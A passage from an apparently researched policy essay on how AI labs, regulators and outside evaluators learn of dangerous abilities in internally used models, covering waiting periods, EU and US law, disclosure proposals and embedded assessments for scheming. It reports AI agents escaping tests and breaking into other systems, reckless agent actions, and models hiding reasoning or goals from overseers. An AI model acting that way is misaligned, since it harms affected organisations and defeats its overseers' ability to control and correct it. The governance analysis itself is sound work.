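| OpenAI's monitoring | Unauthorised, destructive or evasive actions | Probably nothing, because the model followed a permitted request |
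| OpenAI's classifiers for internal use | Help with hacking or biological weapons | May block the request, but can't tell whether the ability is new |
| OpenAI's training safety cases | Weaknesses in the argument for continuing a run | Could reopen the case if the ability contradicts one of its assumptions |

The classifiers could even hide an ability. If they block an employee's request, the employee may never find out that the model could have given a much better answer than its predecessor. A lab could have its safety team try blocked requests on a version without safeguards.

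Safety cases offer the best way to act on what employees notice in informal testing. OpenAI wants a plan for pausing all related training at once if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw. If the case relies on a model being unable to break out of a virtual machine, and an engineer watches it do so in a sandbox, training should pause. But an unexpected skill at growing viruses might not affect any of the arguments about isolation or monitoring. To cover such discoveries, each safety case could list the abilities that the model is assumed to lack, and require any employee who sees evidence of one to report it.

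Record-keeping also helps, but has a similar limit. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of agents' activity in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal deployment, which reviewers could search for results like the engineer's. An afternoon of prompting in a research environment arguably falls outside all three categories, so there may be no record of it unless the researcher kept one.

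OpenAI also lets any employee propose that the company publish an account of an incident. If people disagree, its Safety Advisory Group decides. To use this process for a surprising ability, an employee would currently have to argue that the model's success was an incident. A lab could easily extend the right to cover surprising abilities, with the report going to the evaluation team first.

### A fixed wait before internal use

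In November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a rule that would apply whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. For each checkpoint, a lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Nobody at the lab could use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a set number of days had passed. Legislators would set the wait, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90.

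Changing the weights changes the hash, so the auditor could check, without holding the weights, that staff were using the checkpoint the lab had filed. The lab could continue to train the checkpoint during the wait. Annawang considered blocking further training as well but decided against it, partly because it would give labs a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

The rule would cover a whole family of models, including checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training, as soon as any checkpoint in the family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A lab that wrongly claimed a family was not covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

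In this invented example, the wait is ten days.

| Date | What happens | What staff may do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The lab saves checkpoint A during post-training and files its hash. | Safety testing of A only |
| 6 March | A tester finds that A can write exploits the previous model couldn't. | The same, while a formal evaluation begins |
| 9 March | The lab saves checkpoint B and files its hash. | Safety testing of A and B |
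| 12 March | A's wait ends. | Ordinary work with A |
| 19 March | B's wait ends. | Ordinary work with A and B |
| 23 March | Training finishes, and the lab files the final checkpoint, C. | Safety testing of C, and ordinary work with A and B |
| 2 April | C's wait ends. | Ordinary work with all three |

With a 90-day wait, staff could not use A until 31 May or C until 21 June.

The benefit of the rule is that the tester makes the discovery six days before anyone can use A for ordinary work. But the wait ends on 12 March even if the evaluation has not finished, because the rule sets a minimum time and does not require a good result. Annawang mentions a possible variant in which staff wait for a condition instead of a date. It would be better to combine the two, so that staff wait at least ten days, and longer if the evaluators have an unresolved finding.

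#### What the wait would cost

Under a ten-day rule, once the first wait is over, a lab that files a checkpoint every week always has a usable one that is between 10 and 17 days old. If it files every 30 days, its newest usable checkpoint can be up to 40 days old. Filing more often therefore lets the lab use newer checkpoints and gives testers more checkpoints to examine.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a related rule to slow AI's contribution to its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. He includes such "speed limits" among five principles for legislation. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

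Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Research slowed only a little because it continued with the best model already in use, which was not far behind the new one. Gould and Bostock see the short delay as a weakness, since Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. For a lab that mainly wants time to test, the result suggests that waiting would slow research fairly little. But the estimates depend on the forecasting model and cover only AI research, while annawang's rule would also delay all other internal work.

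Others would slow research differently. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively conclude that limiting the share of computing power labs spend on improving AI would be about as good as a delay, or slightly better, and they would ideally have both. But this limit would still let staff use an untested checkpoint on its first day. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would allow labs to use only publicly released models for their own research. Compliance with this rule is easy to check, but the rule would give a lab a reason to release a dangerous model sooner.

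#### How a lab could evade it

A company could most easily get around the rule by describing ordinary work as safety testing. For example, it could say that an agent fixing bugs in its training software was being tested for how it behaves at work, which would be partly true. The auditor would need to see what happened to the output. If the company kept the bug fixes, it had used the checkpoint for more than testing.

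A lab could also obey the rule without learning anything, by filing hashes automatically and leaving the checkpoints untouched for ten days, so the auditor should ask for a record of the tests. A hash proves which weights the lab filed, but not who has run them. Detecting secret use would require access logs or records from the computers.

A more awkward weakness of the coverage rule is that the wait applies only if a checkpoint is substantially more capable, and someone has to try the checkpoint to find that out. An engineer's surprising result could therefore bring a whole family of models under the rule. This gives informal findings more force than any of the labs' current frameworks do, but it also gives managers a reason to hope that nobody gets such a result. The penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption would help only if the auditor could see what staff had known.

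Exact hashes create a problem for honest labs too. If testers find a fault on day nine and the lab fixes it with a little more training, the weights change and the wait starts again. Staff might then get the faulty version before the fixed one. Annawang suggests that the wait could be counted from an earlier checkpoint that is sufficiently similar. But someone would have to decide what counts as similar, and a few days of fine-tuning can change a model's abilities a great deal.

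#### Leaving room to explore

A ban on everything except safety testing could end informal probing when it would be most useful. If only the evaluation team may use a checkpoint, an engineer who wonders whether it can write an exploit overnight cannot try it. The lab also loses evidence from everyday work, where Mythos Preview's reckless actions appeared. If Anthropic had run the tests from its 24-hour review for ten days, it might have found no more of these actions, and the same incidents could have happened ten days later.

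The rule would work better if any employee could explore the model freely as part of safety testing, provided that the model runs in a sandbox, the software records every session, and nobody uses the output for other work. Employees could bring copies of their real tasks, which would make the sessions more like everyday use without giving the model access to live systems. An engineer could still ask for an exploit on the first night, and the lab would have at least nine days to investigate before hundreds of her colleagues began using the checkpoint for their work.

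## What regulators and outside evaluators can see

None of the main laws on frontier AI in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to report a dangerous ability that an employee notices in an unreleased model. All three jurisdictions have some rules on internal use, but most legal duties begin when a company offers a model to outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how these laws treat models that a company uses only internally.

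### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, with nearly identical provisions on internal use. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so they require a company to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model.

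Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review these assessments when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use.

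Neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use the model, how many company systems the model can reach, or how much staff rely on its output. So it is unclear when a model in training comes under the rules, though a few researchers prompting a checkpoint for an afternoon would hardly count.

An employee's discovery would not by itself oblige the company to tell the state anything. The quarterly summaries describe assessments the company has made, so it can leave out a result that nobody has assessed. The rules on incidents don't fill this gap. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition of an incident covers injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape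 control, but not a skill that a model shows when someone asks for it.

New York, unlike California, also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. Officials then know which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have.

OpenAI complies with California's law through its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internal models only in some cases.

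### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones.

Whether the Act covers an internal model depends on several definitions. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system to others or for its "own use". For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, however, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that staff use for real work, because such use usually involves connecting the model to tools and company systems. They acknowledge that nobody has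 tested these boundaries.

Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. This notice can come before training ends, but it does not show what the model can do.

Companies that sign the Code must assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. They must evaluate a model after certain changes in the computing power used to train it, the computing power it uses to answer, or the tools and systems it can reach. They must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, and reassess the model when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" their earlier argument that it is safe.

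An employee's discovery could provide those grounds. None of the other rules gives an informal finding as much legal force. But the company decides what is material, and if the checkpoint is of a completely new model, there may be no earlier safety argument for the finding to undermine.

The Commission also sees little of what happens inside a company. Developers submit detailed model reports when they place a model on the market. According to Kwon and Casper, for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its processes, and reports of serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the company might owe a detailed report on an internal model too.

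| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover a checkpoint still in training? | Unclear until staff use it "extensively" | Also unclear, but the developer must register before development | Yes, if the model comes under the Act |
| What must the company report about internal use? | A confidential summary of its risk assessments | The same | Mainly its safety framework |
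| How often? | Quarterly | Quarterly | After material changes |
| Must it disclose an ability that staff notice? | No | No | Not directly, but it may have to reassess the model |

### One discovery under these laws

Suppose that on 12 January an engineer in California tries a checkpoint on an isolated machine and finds that it can take control of the software that runs water treatment plants. She tells her manager, who is interested but takes no action. The lab saves a new checkpoint every week, and 300 employees start using a recent one to write code on 2 February.

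Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the laws, and all three apply to this invented case. One is the blurred line between research and deployment. The engineer's session looks like ordinary research. By 2 February, the model is doing the company's work, but it is also helping to build the next model, so the lab could argue that this is still development. Under SB 53, the lab also has to decide whether 300 people writing code with the model counts as extensive use. If the lab decides that it does, it must review its risk assessments, but these won't include the engineer's result unless someone has told the evaluators.

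Another gap comes from rules written as if a model stays the same between assessments. The lab might fine-tune its model on company code one week and connect it to a new tool the next. Each change could be too small to count as a substantial modification under the lab's own definition, even though together they make the model much more capable. By the time the quarterly summary arrives at the end of March, 78 days after the engineer's discovery, the lab has saved 11 more checkpoints.

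Regulators depend on the company for nearly everything they know. When a company releases a model, users, researchers and journalists quickly find out what it can do, as they did with o3's ability to work out where photographs were taken. Nobody outside the company can test an internal model this way. The state receives a summary without the underlying test results and has no independent way to check it. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and weights. But they would first have to know which company to ask, and the law's ban on deploying a model without complying would not affect a model that never left the company.

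Regulators in some other industries get involved earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people. But a checkpoint may last only a week, so a regulator that wanted to approve each one would have to work much faster than a drug agency does. Requiring companies to keep records that inspectors can examine later would be more practical.

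### The research exemption and the Commission's inquiries

The AI Act has two easily confused exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them. It should not cover a model that speeds up the development of commercial products. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. On their reading, this exemption ends once staff start using the model for real work.

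The difference became important in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests because of its research exemption.

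Their argument is plausible for a model that has been used only for testing. It is weaker if employees were already working with the same model, because the company may then have put it into service. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they meant to test their models in a sealed environment, and that an accidental escape does not make this a real-world test.

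If the lawyers are right, the exemption would also cover most informal probing, since an engineer trying out a new checkpoint looks even more like research than a planned hacking test does. The Commission might then have no authority during the period when staff are most likely to discover a new ability.

### Employees who report to outsiders

SB 53 protects employees who report concerns, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and must update anyone who uses it every month on the investigation. An evaluator who tests a model for hacking skills would probably be covered, but an engineer who discovers such a skill by chance probably wouldn't be, even though she may be the only person who knows about it.

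A lab could reduce this problem by requiring in writing that everyone who tries new checkpoints report dangerous results. That would strengthen these testers' claim to be responsible for managing the risk, although a court might disagree.

New York's law has no equivalent protection. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Since no law forbids a company from having a model with a dangerous ability, the engineer would have to show that her employer had neglected a duty, such as assessing the risk.

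Company policies can go further than the law. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. Employees have also had a 24-hour anonymous reporting line since April 2024. These measures protect an employee who wants to speak, but they don't help her recognise that a strange result is worth reporting. Kwon and Casper point out that whistleblowing depends on insiders who notice a problem, understand why it matters to regulators and accept the risk to their careers.

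### What companies could disclose about internal models

The laws require companies to assess internal risks but don't specify what they must reveal about internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists four groups of questions for companies to answer.

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few benchmarks related to AI research, what share of the company's internal computing they use, and whether they are far ahead of public models in areas such as hacking.
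- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards the company uses, whether it has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests of misalignment.
- **Governance:** who may use the models, which uses the company bans, and how staff report incidents.

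Companies would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The public would get general summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would receive the sensitive details.

The question about large advances over public models comes closest to covering what staff have found. If the engineer's lab had confirmed her result, an honest answer would include it. The suggested benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, probably wouldn't reveal it, because they test AI research and programming. A model could get much better at attacking water systems while its scores on both barely changed.

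Timing is another problem. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important company systems. A checkpoint that staff have only tried out of curiosity doesn't meet this definition. In the invented case, the lab would therefore have nothing to disclose on 12 January but something to disclose on 2 February, when the model began to write code. Reports could easily also include what staff had discovered outside planned tests since the last report, and what the company did about it.

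Charnock and colleagues discuss several objections. A company that reveals how it divides its computing power may give away its strategy, and rivals who learn that it is moving resources to internal research may speed up their own work. The suggested benchmarks are also hard to run reliably. Reporting only general summaries deals with much of the first concern, but regulators could still object to how a company uses its models. Charnock and colleagues accept this and argue that companies benefit from finding such problems early. They cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

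### Training-run assessments

Reports of this kind describe models that are already in use. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also examine how a model developed during post-training. They would look at intermediate checkpoints, training data and how the company responded to warning signs.

The main purpose of testing during training is to detect scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its aims or abilities. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its developers can't follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint may be clumsier or easier to understand, so it could reveal something the final model conceals. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks such testing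 is worth establishing even if this is only plausible.

In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders either send the company a fixed set of tests to run or question the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because they can follow up on strange answers. In a data inspection, they go further and examine what the model learned from. Scheming in an artificial test is worrying, but it would be much worse if the model had schemed during real training and been rewarded for it, which only the training records can show.

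A process review covers the company's decisions. Each time developers go back to an earlier checkpoint, add data or repair a faulty task, they record what they saw and what they did about it. Apollo wants outsiders to see these records because repairs that are each reasonable can have a bad combined effect. If developers repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer examples, they may only teach it to hide such reasoning.

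| Assessment | Access it needs | Would it reveal the engineer's discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Intermediate checkpoints, or the results of tests the company runs on them, with the models' raw reasoning | Only if the outsiders test that skill on a checkpoint that has it |
| Data inspection | Training examples, reinforcement learning tasks and scoring, and records of the model's attempts | Only if the model used the skill during training |
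| Process review | A log of what developers saw and how they responded, with secrets removed if necessary | Yes, if they changed the training because of it |

Without a log, outsiders may not know which checkpoints to test. Suppose a lab saves 1,800 checkpoints, as the K2 Team did in pretraining, and outsiders test every 90th one, or 20 in total. Suppose also that an ability appears in only five neighbouring checkpoints, which is about how long OLMo 3's collapse and recovery on one test would have lasted at that rate of saving. The outsiders would then have about a 6% chance (5 in 90) of testing a checkpoint with the ability. If a log recorded which checkpoint and prompt the engineer used, a single test might be enough.

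The process log is therefore the best of these tools for revealing informal findings, but it has a serious gap. It records decisions and the observations that led to them, so it would omit anything that staff noticed and ignored. OpenAI's researchers reacted in much this way to Mayne's discovery that GPT-4 could follow a video. The log would also need to include surprising results that the company decided not to act on, and why.

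Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it plans to carry out such assessments itself. It argues that outside experts can work efficiently by serving several companies, which requires the practice to become common. But Apollo doubts that the assessments would save companies much money by finding faults, and it concedes that nobody yet knows how to test properly for scheming. O'Brien, who works at a separate research institute, supports Apollo's complaint about access, arguing that evaluators such as Apollo and METR lack the time and access to models that rigorous testing requires.

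#### Secrecy and cost

Companies have good reason to worry that outside evaluators will leak secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as a new training method. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much an evaluator may copy. These controls can't stop an evaluator from describing a training method to someone else, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements like those that financial auditors and security firms already work under.

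Apollo suggests starting with older training runs, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The company could also run the evaluators' search on its own data and return only the scores. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too, because a company that sees their private test questions could undermine the test.

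These concerns matter less for informal findings. A note that a checkpoint succeeded at a dangerous task in seven of 20 attempts reveals nothing about how the company trained it. Rivals could learn from the note that the company is ahead, and the prompt itself may be dangerous, but the company can share both with a regulator or evaluator in confidence.

Apollo expects the burden to be manageable because assessments can run alongside training, whereas testing the final model may delay its release. Apollo is probably right about delays, but the developer's engineers would still have to answer questions and prepare records, and Apollo describes developers' alignment teams as rushed. Automatic logging would save the engineers much of that time.

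### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Some of this access began in autumn 2026. An embedded evaluator works inside a company temporarily but is still employed by an outside organisation. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. On 22 September, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of these principles gives companies time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

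Apollo's part is the broadest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They would check whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI promised to give Apollo selected checkpoints and "training intervention records", which sound much like the log in a process review.

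METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples of its checkpoints, training records and monitoring records. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, would mainly help OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

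Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, without payment, and would have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which provides a real check on OpenAI's managers. But Transluce could not publish results about internal-only models, so the public would not learn what it found in them.

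All four projects concern alignment or safeguards. None is designed to test what a model can do when a user asks for something dangerous, so evaluators would probably learn of the engineer's discovery only if she told them.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said of conversations with employees, "They help you find your blind spots." But Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. None of the evaluators can read the company's Slack, where Mayne posted his discovery about video.

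Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and evaluators should check what they hear even without it. But it also gives OpenAI a large say over which informal evidence Apollo can publish, because such evidence is often impossible to confirm without the original checkpoint and prompt.

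OpenAI told NPR that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

In early December, Apollo complained publicly that it was getting less than it had expected. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during their talks.

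Nightingale sided with Apollo and considered the access insufficient to check the assessment's claims. If OpenAI did limit Apollo to part of one training run, Apollo could hardly establish whether models had ever tried to undermine their controls during internal use. But Apollo knew the pilot was limited when it accepted. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

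Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may give Apollo more access later, but his published reply does not specify which models or records Apollo will see. The two companies were still negotiating in early December. Apollo has kept the right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work, so even a narrow assessment should show readers what OpenAI withheld.
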